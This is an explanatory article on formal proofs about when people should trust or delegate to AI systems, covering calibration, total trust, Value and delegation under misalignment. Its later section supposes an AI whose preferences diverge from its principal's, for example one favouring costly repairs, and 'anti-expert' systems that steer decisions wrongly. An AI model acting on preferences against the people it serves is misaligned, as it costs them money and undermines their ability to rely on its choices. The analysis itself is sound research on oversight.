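# Formal Proofs About When Humans Should Trust AI Systems

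## What a proof about trust has to define

A formal proof about trust in AI is a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, a person does better by deferring to an AI system than by deciding alone. Some proofs in the same literature instead show that deferring is a mistake under certain conditions, or that no system can have every property a cautious person would want. The results come from epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge and belief), machine learning, game theory, computability theory and agent foundations (the study of idealised reasoning agents, mostly for AI safety).

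In these proofs, "trust" means different things. In some it is an attitude towards a forecaster's numbers, in others the act of handing over a decision, and in others the absence of any wish to reprogram the system. A reader who applies a conclusion from one proof to another without noticing the change of meaning will make mistakes, so the definitions come first. The *principal* is the person who decides whether to defer or delegate.

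### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Engineers faced this problem well before modern AI. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on what the machine outputs or does. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator can trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

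People can also rely on AI advice more than their answers to a trust questionnaire would predict. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

Reliance is much easier to put into a theorem than trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, a definition that doesn't involve feelings. A theorem about reliance also stays true however philosophers settle a dispute about whether people can trust AI at all. Everett and colleagues report that some philosophers think nobody can really trust an AI system, because trust requires a partner with good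 will or commitments. On this view, what people call trust in AI is only reliance.

*Trustworthiness* is how well the AI would serve a principal who relied on it. This is a fact about the system and its circumstances. The principal may be wrong about it, so a proof has to treat the principal's beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness as a separate premise.

*Trust calibration* means matching trust to trustworthiness. The idea goes back to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a human supervisor must "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes that definition and narrows it to deciding, case by case, whether to accept the AI's recommendation. In its example, an examiner at a parole hearing favours release but the AI advises against it. Knowing that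 the AI scored 99% in testing does not help the examiner much, because this may be the one case in a hundred that the AI gets wrong, or a kind of case that was absent from the test.

A principal can trust an AI the right amount in general and still trust it in the wrong cases. Suppose an AI gives good advice on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the principal follows its advice in exactly 80. The principal's general level of trust then matches the AI's accuracy. But if those 80 cases include all 20 pieces of bad advice, the principal has also rejected 20 pieces of good advice and made 40 mistakes, where following the AI every time would have led to 20. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that try to measure *appropriate reliance*, the case-by-case skill of telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. It concludes that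 measures of trust do not show whether people have this skill.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a further condition from research on automation, that trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Someone who trusts a good system because they like its voice would fail that test, even if their level of trust happens to be right. Under a theorem that only compares the level of trust with the level of trustworthiness, that person's trust would still count as calibrated.

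### Credences, payoffs and decisions

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat less likely than not, and would consider £4 a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains.

In a *decision problem*, the principal must choose one of a set of options, and each option's payoff depends on how the world turns out. The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers for how much the principal values each outcome. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a small example about umbrellas.

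| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −3 | 0 |

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. At a credence of 0.4 in rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, and leaving it has 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 0 = −1.2, so the principal should take it. At a credence of 0.1, the figures are −0.9 and −0.3, so the principal should leave it. In general, with credence *p* in rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of *p* − 1 and leaving it has −3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.25, so the principal should take the umbrella whenever *p* is above 0.25.

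The same framework covers deferring to an AI, where the principal can either adopt the AI's probability as their own credence and then choose, or let the AI choose. Either way, a proof that deferring is better usually compares the expected utility of deferring with that of not deferring, and it matters a good deal whose probabilities are used.

### A calibrated forecaster can be useless

A *calibrated prediction* comes from a forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 7 of the 10 days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and their other stated probabilities also match the outcomes.

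This is worth having. Take ten days with a forecast of 40%, four of them wet. The principal takes the umbrella each day, expects −0.6 a day, and collects −1 on each of the six dry days. The total is −6, exactly as expected. Höltgen proves the general version. Write *p*ᵢ for the forecast on day *i*, *y*ᵢ for what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), and *u*ᵢ(1) and *u*ᵢ(0) for the payoffs with and without rain. Then

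$$\sum_i \left[y_i u_i(1) + (1-y_i)u_i(0)\right] = \sum_i \left[p_i u_i(1) + (1-p_i)u_i(0)\right]$$

provided the forecasts are calibrated within each group of days that share a payoff. The left side is what the principal actually gets and the right side is what the principal expected. The proof sorts the days by payoff. Within a group, calibration means that the forecasts add up to the number of wet days, so each payoff turns up as often as the forecasts implied, and multiplying and adding does the rest.

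A calibrated forecast is not necessarily informative. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. With the first, the owner of the umbrella takes it only when it rains and loses nothing. With the second, the forecast is always above 25%, so the owner takes the umbrella every day, at an average loss of 0.5. Anyone who knew that it rains half the time would do the same without a forecaster.

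The second forecaster always states the *base rate*, the overall frequency of rain. To tell the two forecasters apart, Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. It is the sum of a part that measures miscalibration and a part called the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Both forecasters score 0 for miscalibration, but the perfect forecaster scores 0 for refinement and the base-rate forecaster scores 0.25.

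A forecaster can also be miscalibrated and very useful. A third forecaster, slightly modified from another of Foster and Hart's cases, says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry day. These forecasts are miscalibrated because it always rains after an 80% forecast and never after a 20% forecast. But the umbrella threshold lies between 20% and 80%, so the principal makes the right choice every day.

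Calibration of the AI is a property of a list of forecasts and outcomes, whereas calibration of trust relates a person to a system. A principal who has noticed that it rains on only 40% of the days marked "70%", and who reads every 70% as 40%, has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated forecaster. A principal who plans the week around the forecaster who always says 50%, believing that calibration means expertise, trusts a calibrated forecaster too much. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a suitable randomised procedure.

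### How the theorems work

Every result about trust has premises about the principal, the AI and the situation, and a conclusion that the proof guarantees only if all the premises hold. In the umbrella case, the premises are that the payoffs in the table stay the same every day, that the AI is calibrated at each number it outputs, and that the principal cares about the total payoff and takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is above some fixed threshold. The conclusion is that a threshold of 25% earns at least as high an actual total as any other threshold.

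The theorem compares thresholds with one another, so it is equally true of a forecaster who says 50% every day, and it gives no reason to consult that forecaster at all. When a proof concludes that something "does better", readers should check what it is being compared with.

The theorem assumes that payoffs are constant. Suppose instead that wind turns umbrellas inside out, so that on windy days rain costs 3 with or without one, and carrying one on a dry day still costs 1. The forecast is 40% on each of 100 days, half of them windy, and it rains on 40, so the forecasts are calibrated. But all 40 wet days are windy. A principal who knows that umbrellas don't work in wind, and takes the 40% at face value, will carry one on calm days and leave it behind on windy days. The expected total is 50 × (−0.6) + 50 × (−1.2) = −90. The actual total is −170, because the principal carries an umbrella on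 50 dry, calm days and gets wet on 40 windy ones. Never carrying an umbrella would have cost 120. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its premise was false. When payoffs depend on wind, the forecasts have to be calibrated on windy and calm days separately.

The theorems differ in what a reader may conclude from them. The umbrella result gives a *sufficient condition*: if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. If a premise fails, the conclusion may be true or false. For example, the 80-and-20 forecaster violates the calibration premise but still serves the principal perfectly.

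An *equivalence* is stronger because the conclusion holds if and only if the condition does. In a simple example from Höltgen, a set of forecasts adds up to the number of events that happened, and a forecast is added for something certain to happen. The enlarged set still adds up to the number of events if and only if the new forecast is exactly 1. If the condition of an equivalence fails, the conclusion must fail too, but the wording of the conclusion still matters. Total trust, a condition on how closely a principal's expectations follow an expert's, holds if and only if deferring to the expert does at least as well in *every* decision problem. If total trust fails, deferring does worse in at least one possible decision, but the principal may never face that decision.

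*Impossibility results* show that no system can meet every requirement on a list. For example, no deterministic forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration against all possible weather. Suppose it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. Then every day marked 30% is wet, every day marked 60% is dry, and every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. A designer therefore has to drop a requirement. Foster and Vohra dropped determinism. The argument fails if the procedure draws its forecast at random and the weather cannot depend on the result of the draw. Such a proof also does not show that any particular forecaster will be miscalibrated in practice, because real weather does not depend on the forecast, though people and AI systems sometimes do respond to predictions about themselves.

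*Equilibrium results* come from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose a developer decides whether to test an AI system carefully and a principal decides whether to rely on it. If the developer tests the system and the principal relies on it, each gets 2. If the principal relies on an untested system, the principal gets −1 and the developer, who faces complaints, gets 1. If the principal doesn't rely on the system, the principal gets 0 and the developer gets −1 if it paid for tests or 0 if it didn't. Testing with reliance is an equilibrium, and so is no testing with no reliance. A proof that the good outcome is an equilibrium therefore shows that it would last once reached, but not whether the parties will reach it.

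### Why anyone wants such proofs

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, leads a programme that aims to clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI systems, because "a proposed AI safety technique is only as good as its safety argument". Demski wants researchers to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to their conclusions, but considers it impossible to prove absolute safety from no assumptions. Demski adds that observation is a weaker guide when intelligent agents are involved, because they can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often deliberately. The programme began with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) worked on tiling, the property of an agent that does not want to change itself. They listed human trust in AI as one application, but conceded that such theorems are a long way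 from giving significant practical advice. More recently, Demski has asked when one learning process, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another that represents progress in AI.

AI systems now do much of the proving, so more of the difficulty lies in choosing the premises. In *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, Demski describes using Anthropic's Claude to develop results about trust and check them in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of any real system, and Demski warns that adding assumptions is an easy way to fudge a result. Several times, Demski and a collaborator also found big gaps between the English summary of a result and what Lean had verified.

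## When deferring to an expert is worth it for every decision

The most general theorem about deference comes from epistemology. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a principal to prefer an expert's judgement in every possible decision problem. The condition concerns what the principal believes about the expert. The expert can be a person, a body of evidence or the objective chances. It only has to assign a probability to every event in question, so an AI system that outputs probabilities can also be the expert.

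The principal usually doesn't know in advance what the expert's probabilities will be. A *probability frame* represents this uncertainty as a finite list of worlds, meaning ways things could be, and, for each world, the expert's probabilities if that world is the real one. Suppose a company will consult whichever of two AI systems, A and B, scored higher on a test that nobody has marked yet. In world *a*, A scored higher and is the expert, and in world *b* the expert is B. A gives world *a* a probability of 80%, while B gives it 10%.

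| | Expert's credence in *a* | Expert's credence in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| If *a* is true (the expert is A) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If *b* is true (the expert is B) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The principal knows this table but not which row applies, and has a credence of 0.5 in each world.

### Why the principal can't simply copy the expert

The traditional principle of deference is *Reflection*: on learning the expert's credences, adopt them. Write π for the principal's credences, *P* for the expert's credences, whatever they are, and ρ for one particular set of credences that they might be. Reflection then requires, for every event *q*,

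$$\pi(q \mid P = \rho) = \rho(q).$$

This fails for *modest* experts, which are not certain that their own credences are the expert's. System A is modest because it gives a 20% chance to B being the expert. Modesty seems fairly common, since the best-informed person in a room may well not know it.

Suppose the principal learns that the expert's credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Only A has those credences, so A must be the expert and *a* must be true. The principal's credence in *a* must therefore rise to 1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.8. The same conflict arises with every modest expert, because "the expert's credences are ρ" is itself an event. A principal who learns that this event is true becomes certain of it, while a modest expert with those credences still doubts it. Under Reflection, then, a principal can defer to an expert only if already sure that the expert has no doubts about what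 the expert's credences are.

The popular repair, *New Reflection*, tells the principal to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert:

$$\pi(q \mid P = \rho) = \rho(q \mid P = \rho).$$

If A learned that it had scored higher, it would raise its credence in *a* from 0.8 to 1, and the principal would do the same. New Reflection therefore removes the clash, but it is much too permissive. If the frame is changed to (0.2, 0.8; 0.8, 0.2), where the semicolon separates the two rows, each system puts 80% on the *other* having scored higher. Whichever system is the expert then favours the wrong answer, and the principal knows this in advance. The principal still satisfies New Reflection, because either system would become certain of the truth on learning that it was the expert.

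Dorst and colleagues call such a source an anti-expert. Suppose a principal has to bet on which of two systems scored higher, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A principal who picks a system without delegating expects 0. A principal who delegates loses 1 for certain, because the expert always backs the lower-scoring system. New Reflection concerns the opinions the expert would have once corrected, but a principal who delegates gets the uncorrected ones.

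### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. Take any decision problem, and let *S* be the strategy of choosing, in each world, an option with the highest expected utility by the expert's credences in that world. The principal *values* the expert if, for every decision problem and every option *O* in it,

$$E_\pi(S) \ge E_\pi(O).$$

Here *E*π is the expected utility calculated from the principal's own credences. This condition is called *Value*. The strategy combines the expert's probabilities with the principal's payoffs, so it does not cover an AI with different preferences.

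The bet has a very different result in the original frame, (0.8, 0.2; 0.1, 0.9). If *a* is true, A expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from backing *a* and −0.6 from backing *b*, so it backs *a* and wins. If *b* is true, B expects −0.8 from backing *a* and 0.8 from backing *b*, so it backs *b* and wins. Delegating is therefore worth 1, compared with 0 for deciding alone.

Value also covers every other bet. Suppose a bet on *a* is worth taking only above some break-even credence. If the break-even point is below 0.1, both systems accept, as would the principal, so delegating changes nothing. If it is between 0.1 and 0.8, A accepts and B declines, which is the right choice in both worlds. If it is above 0.8, both systems decline, as would the principal, whose credence is only 0.5. Delegating is therefore sometimes better and never worse, even though the principal violates Reflection.

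Nobody can check every decision problem one at a time, so a condition on the credences themselves would help. Dorst had earlier proposed one, which requires that when you learn the expert's credence in an event is at least *t*, your own credence in it be at least *t*. He extended this condition to conditional probabilities and conjectured that the extended version was equivalent to Value. Two of his co-authors found a counterexample using computational methods.

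| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 |

This principal meets Dorst's condition for every event. But the expert expects the gamble to pay 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world, and so always accepts it. The principal expects it to pay −0.26 and would rather decline. So a principal can trust an expert on every yes-or-no question and still not want to delegate a choice whose payoff takes three different values.

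*Total trust* closes the gap by applying the same idea to quantities. Let *X* be anything with a numerical value in each world, such as a payoff or the number of inches of rain. The principal totally trusts the expert if, for every *X* and every threshold *t*,

$$E_\pi(X \mid E_P(X) \ge t) \ge t.$$

If the principal learns that the expert's expected value for a quantity *X* is at least *t*, the principal's own expected value for *X* must then be at least *t* too. The condition also covers probabilities, because an event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the counterexample, *X* is the gamble. The principal already knows that the expert's expected value will be at least 0.3, so confirming this leaves the principal's own at −0.26.

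### Why total trust and Value are equivalent

One half of the proof shows that whenever total trust fails, there is a decision the principal would not want to delegate. Suppose that, on learning that the expert expects *X* to be at least *t*, the principal would expect *X* to be only *r*, which is less than *t*. The decision is a choice between *X* and a sure payment *s*, where *s* is between *r* and *t* and above every estimate below *t* that the expert might have. The expert takes *X* when its estimate is at least *t* and takes the payment otherwise. The principal values the first case at *r*, which is less than *s*, and the second at exactly *s*, so the principal would rather take the payment than delegate.

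Suppose the anti-expert chooses between a sure payment of 0.5 and *X*, which pays 1 in *a* and nothing in *b*. In *a*, the expert expects 0.2 from *X*, so it takes the sure payment. In *b*, it expects 0.8 from *X*, so it takes *X* and gets nothing. Delegating is worth 0.25, half of what the principal could have had for certain.

The other half shows that total trust rules out any such decision. Suppose total trust holds, but in some decision problem the principal expects an option *O* to beat the expert's strategy *S*. At least one candidate expert must also expect *O* to beat *S*, since if every candidate expected *O* to do no better than *S*, total trust would make the principal expect the same. (A modest candidate can expect *O* to beat *S* because it leaves open that another candidate will be making the choice.) Let *t* be the largest advantage over *S* that any candidate expects from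 any option, and let *M* be that option.

*M* must be that candidate's favourite option, because otherwise its favourite would have a larger advantage. The same is true for any other candidate that expects an advantage of *t* from *M*. If no candidate has ties between options, all of these candidates choose *M*. In their worlds, following *S* means taking *M*, so the actual advantage of *M* over *S* is zero. A principal who learns that the expert expects an advantage of at least *t* will therefore expect an advantage of zero. This contradicts total trust, which requires the principal to expect an advantage of at least *t*, a positive number.

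Ties make the full proof much longer, and Dorst and colleagues use geometry for it. With three worlds, every set of credences is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one world. The points at which *X* has an expected value of exactly *t* form a straight line across the triangle. With more worlds they form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a flat surface in higher dimensions. Total trust means that if the principal learns which side of such a line the expert's credences are on, the principal's updated credences will be on that side too.

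The separating hyperplane theorem applies to a finite set of points and the region made up of all their weighted averages. If another point lies outside that region, a hyperplane separates it from the region. So if the principal's credences are not a weighted average of the candidate experts' credences, some hyperplane separates every candidate's credences from the principal's. The coefficients in its equation are the payoffs of a gamble that every candidate accepts and the principal would refuse. The payoffs of 29, −3 and −13 in the counterexample are such coefficients.

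The theorem also gives a condition on the candidates. A candidate is *modestly informed* if its credences are a weighted average of the credences it would have on learning that it is the expert and the actual credences of the other candidates it leaves open. The principal totally trusts the expert exactly when every candidate the principal leaves open is modestly informed and the principal's credences are a weighted average of theirs. This is easy to check. A would have a credence of 1 in *a* on learning that it was the expert, and B's credence in *a* is 0.1. A's actual credence of 0.8 is seven-ninths of 1 plus two-ninths of 0.1, so A is modestly informed. B passes a similar test, and the principal's credence of 0.5 is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.8. In the anti-expert frame, A is not modestly informed, because its credence of 0.2 cannot be a weighted average of 1 and 0.8.

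A small change in an expert's credences can make it impossible to totally trust the expert. In one three-world frame from the paper, the expert's credences are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the first world, (5/16, 8/16, 3/16) in the second and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) in the third. A principal who thinks all three worlds equally likely totally trusts this expert. If the credences in the second world change to (6/16, 8/16, 2/16), no principal with coherent credences can totally trust it. A gamble that pays 5, −1 and −10 in the three worlds shows why. The expert accepts it only in the second world, where it expects to gain 0.125 but loses 1.

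Value also matters for a principal who plans to adopt all of the expert's credences. Without it, someone can arrange a pair of bets that guarantees the principal a loss, known as a *Dutch book*. Suppose the principal will switch to the anti-expert's credences tomorrow. Today the principal accepts a bet that loses 0.1 in *a* and wins 0.4 in *b*. Tomorrow's bet wins 0.5 in *a* and loses 0.5 in *b*. Under the new credences, the principal will refuse tomorrow's bet if *a* is true and accept it if *b* is true. Either way, the principal loses 0.1 overall. Dorst and colleagues prove that no such pair of bets exists if the principal values the expert, provided the payoffs on offer are the same in every world where the principal might face the choice.

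### Accuracy on every reasonable measure

People presumably defer to experts because they expect experts to be more accurate. Dorst and colleagues prove that this expectation also amounts to total trust, but only if it holds across a wide range of accuracy measures.

They count a measure as reasonable if it is *strictly proper*, meaning that people minimise their expected error only by reporting their real estimate. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 from reporting certainty.

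The theorem is that a principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if the principal expects the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as their own on every strictly proper measure. If total trust fails at some threshold, the principal expects to be more accurate than the expert on some measure that gives extra weight to errors around that threshold. The paper's three-world counterexample uses a measure that gives weight mainly to errors near zero. On this measure, the principal expects an error of 1.082 from their own estimate of the gamble and 1.107 from the expert's.

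No single measure of accuracy is enough to justify handing an AI system every decision. For example, suppose a principal's credences in three worlds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the first or second world is actual, the expert's credences are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the third is actual, the expert shares the principal's credences. The principal expects the expert's Brier score to be at least as good as their own on every event. But on learning that the expert is 90% confident of the first world, the principal would be only 80% confident of it. Now consider a bet that wins 3 in the first world and loses 17 otherwise. The expert accepts it when 90% confident of the first world and declines it otherwise. The principal therefore expects to lose 0.5 by delegating, but would break even by declining the bet.

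Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy, and on their view the equivalence fails. Dorst and colleagues argue instead that if people defer because they expect accuracy, that is a reason to accept many measures. This argument will persuade only those who already want deference and expected accuracy to match.

Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a more direct proof for all quantities at once. It uses a measure from the philosopher Jason Konek that scores credences by the losing gambles they would lead someone to accept and the winning gambles they would lead someone to refuse, with each mistake weighted by the amount at stake. The difference between the expert's expected error and the principal's then depends only on gambles about which they disagree, and total trust means that none of these disagreements counts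 against the expert. A failure of total trust on a single gamble would be too small to affect the score, but Molinari shows that such a failure always extends to a range of nearby gambles. The principal will therefore have the lower expected error on a measure that gives enough weight to that range.

### Trusting an expert on one question

Few people would want a weather forecaster to make all their decisions, so *local trust* applies the same inequality to only one quantity or question. It must also include the reverse inequality, which requires the principal to expect at most *t* on learning that the expert's estimate is at most *t*. In the general case, the reverse follows automatically because the condition for *X* at most *t* is the condition for −*X* at least −*t*.

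*Local Trust*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that explains the theory to non-specialists, has an example about a forecaster, Alice, who gives one of four probabilities of rain.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Principal's credence in rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing Alice, the principal's credence in rain is 40%. Alice is overconfident when she says 75%, so the principal does not reflect her. But if the principal learns only that she said *at least* 75%, the possibilities also include the cases where she is certain and right. The credence is then (1/15 + 0.7 × 1/3) ÷ (1/15 + 1/3), which is exactly 75%, so this threshold is met with no margin. The other thresholds also hold, so the principal totally trusts Alice about rain. If it rained after only 69% of her 75% forecasts,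 total trust would fail, and the principal would do better to decide some bets without deferring to her.

Suppose a bet wins 27 if it rains and loses 73 if it doesn't. A principal whose credence in rain is 40% declines it and gets 0. Alice accepts it whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%. The bet loses 3 on average on the 75% days and wins 27 on the 100% days, so delegating to her is worth −3 × 1/3 + 27 × 1/15 = 0.8. A principal who could hear the forecast first would accept only on the 100% days and make 1.8 on average. Total trust compares delegating with deciding without the forecast. Someone who can read an AI's forecast before acting, and knows how it tends to err, has a third option that may be better than both.

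Alice need not be modest. When an expert is certain to be immodest, total trust on every question is equivalent to Reflection, but trust on a single question is still weaker than Reflection. The accuracy theorem holds for each quantity separately. Valuing an expert on a question implies totally trusting it there, but the converse was still open in 2021, when Dorst and colleagues conjectured it.

Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* uses "local" in a different sense, for a version of Reflection in which the principal learns the expert's probability for one event rather than all of the expert's probabilities. Gallow proves that the two versions differ only for an expert that, at each world in a closed loop, divides its credence equally between that world and the next.

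### Doubts about experts and about the principal's beliefs

Kenny2, a LessWrong commenter and professor of logic and philosophy of science at UC Irvine, liked the trust principle but doubted the underlying idea that some people might actually be experts, and asked whether the results depend on it. The reply was that they don't, because the theorems relate the principal's credences to some unknown probability function, and nobody has to regard its owner as an expert in any deeper sense. This seems mathematically right, but it also means that the theorems can't help the principal find someone worth deferring to.

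The philosopher Joe Roussos had raised that problem the year before in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (2020). He notes that defining an expert as someone to whom one would defer does little to help identify the experts. He also doubts that real people have the beliefs that such principles need. If you open a weather app and read, to your surprise, that London has a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday, the standard model requires you to have already had a credence in a hurricane conditional on each number the app might show. Many people have never considered the question. Roussos was criticising Reflection-style deference, but the objection also applies to total trust, whose inequality conditions on what the expert might think.

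He still defends deferring to imperfectly calibrated experts as a useful simplification, because people often don't know in which direction an expert errs and can expect deferring to work better than making their own uninformed guess. In his alternative, the expert's report directly constrains the principal's new credences, so the principal needs no prior opinion about the report. This alternative does not settle what to do when experts disagree. Total trust doesn't either, since a principal may totally trust each of two AI systems that give different answers.

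Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that the principal in the Alice example seems to know more about Alice's calibration than Alice does. *Local Trust* accepts this and describes Alice as an expert on rain but not on the quality of her own forecasts. It adds that whether the principal trusts her in this sense depends only on how the principal would react to her forecasts, not on her real track record.

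That reply applies to the whole theory, because every expected value in the main theorem is calculated from the principal's credences. Suppose the principal believes that systems A and B fit the frame (0.8, 0.2; 0.1, 0.9), but they are anti-experts. The principal totally trusts the expert and expects delegating to be worth 1, but loses 1. The theorem is still true, since it describes only what the principal should prefer given those beliefs.

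Misplaced confidence can also lead a principal to reject a good system. Suppose the principal in the original frame is instead 95% sure of *a*. The principal then values a bet that wins 1 in *a* and loses 9 in *b* at 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Both systems would decline the bet, so the principal expects 0 from delegating and does not totally trust them. The theorem supports that refusal whether the 95% comes from careful testing or from a hunch.

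The theorem can still expose some mistakes, because an expert must meet certain conditions to be totally trusted. For instance, an expert that is certain of something must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. Levinstein and Spencer's *Bigger, Badder Bugs* applies trust principles to objective chance and argues that these principles conflict with Humean Supervenience, the view that laws and chances depend entirely on the pattern of particular facts. Checking such conditions could also rule out total trust in an AI system, but only for someone who knew what probabilities the system would have in each possible situation. The proofs also cover only finitely many situations. A system that met the conditions would still need a separate test of whether its probabilities track the truth.

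## When to delegate to an AI whose values differ from yours

The total trust theorem applies only to an expert that shares the principal's preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to experts with different preferences. People already delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs, for example when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, so the practical question is how much difference a principal can tolerate.

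The framework has three layers. In the first, the principal is unsure only of the AI's beliefs, as in the total trust theorem. The second adds uncertainty about *value alignment*, meaning how closely the AI's preferences over outcomes match the principal's. The third adds *reach*, the range of options and situations that become possible when the AI acts instead of the principal. For example, an AI that negotiates contracts may get offers the principal would never have received, but it may also get into disputes the principal would never have faced.

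*Universal delegation* means being willing to hand over any decision, and the conditions for it are extremely demanding. *Context-specific delegation* means handing over a particular kind of decision, or accepting some bad choices because the results should be better on average. It can make sense even with a fairly misaligned AI.

### What it takes to hand over every decision

An *act* has a consequence in each world, and the principal and the AI can assign different utilities to the same consequence. The principal has utilities *u*, and the AI has utilities *V* and credences *P*. *P* and *V* are the AI's profile, which the principal doesn't know for sure. [ω] is the set of worlds in which the AI has the same profile as in world ω. As before, to value the AI is to expect delegating to do at least as well as any fixed choice, whatever the menu of acts.

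Theorem 3.4 of the paper has a premise called *clarity*: the AI is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, so it gives no probability to worlds outside [ω]. Given clarity and some conditions on the acts, the principal values the AI if and only if, for all acts *a* and *b* and every world ω,

$$E_\pi(u(a) \mid [\omega]) > E_\pi(u(b) \mid [\omega]) \;\Rightarrow\; E_\omega(V_\omega(a)) > E_\omega(V_\omega(b)).$$

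The left side uses the principal's credences after learning the AI's profile, and the right side uses the AI's own credences and utilities. So if learning the profile would make the principal prefer *a* to *b*, an AI with that profile must also prefer *a* to *b*. It follows that if the AI finds one event more likely than another, the principal must find it at least as likely after learning the profile.

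Suppose a principal is 99% sure that an AI has exactly the right values, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it prefers expensive repairs to cheap ones that work equally well. The principal can choose between a cheap and an expensive repair or delegate the choice to the AI, but the chosen repair will be carried out only if the AI has the bad preference. Delegating makes no difference if the AI has the right values, because no repair happens, and wastes money otherwise, because the AI picks the expensive one. The principal should therefore choose the cheap repair personally. One such decision is enough to rule out delegating every decision, however unlikely the bad preference is.

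The general proof builds the same kind of decision from any disagreement. The decision is guaranteed to exist by a condition called *richness*, which requires that for any two acts, there is also an act that matches one of them in some worlds and the other in the rest. Clarity guarantees that the AI doesn't change its mind, because an AI that is certain of its profile ignores what happens in worlds where its profile is different. The appendix also assumes that an AI with no preference between two acts might choose either, and that there are two acts with fixed consequences, one of which the principal strictly prefers. The proof uses these consequences as prizes in bets to compare the two parties' probabilities.

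In the other direction, if the rankings agree under every profile, the AI always picks the act that the principal would favour on learning the profile. Averaged over the profiles, this is at least as good as any single act. (The AI's way of breaking ties must also be unrelated to which world is actual, or it could by bad luck pick the worse act each time.)

The agreement need not be perfect. An AI that assigns every consequence twice the principal's utility will make the same choices. Credences can differ too, but the more possible consequences there are, the less they can differ without leading to different choices. Suppose the only consequences are winning a prize and losing it, and that after learning the AI's profile the principal is 90% sure of rain, while the AI is 60% sure. Both rank a bet on rain above a bet on dry weather, so they never disagree about which act to choose. But if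 a guaranteed consolation prize worth three-quarters of the main one is added, the principal will prefer to bet on rain and the AI will take the consolation prize.

### A bet on rain

Much larger disagreements can be harmless if the principal faces only certain kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The principal has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The AI's credence is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the principal believes the AI is extremely underconfident: if its credence is 0.6, it will certainly rain, and if it is 0.4, it certainly won't.

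At a price below 0.4, the AI buys the ticket whatever its credence, as the principal would. At a price above 0.6, neither would buy it. Between these prices, the AI buys only when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 and deciding alone is worth nothing. Delegating is no worse than deciding alone at any price, so the principal should delegate even without knowing what the ticket will cost.

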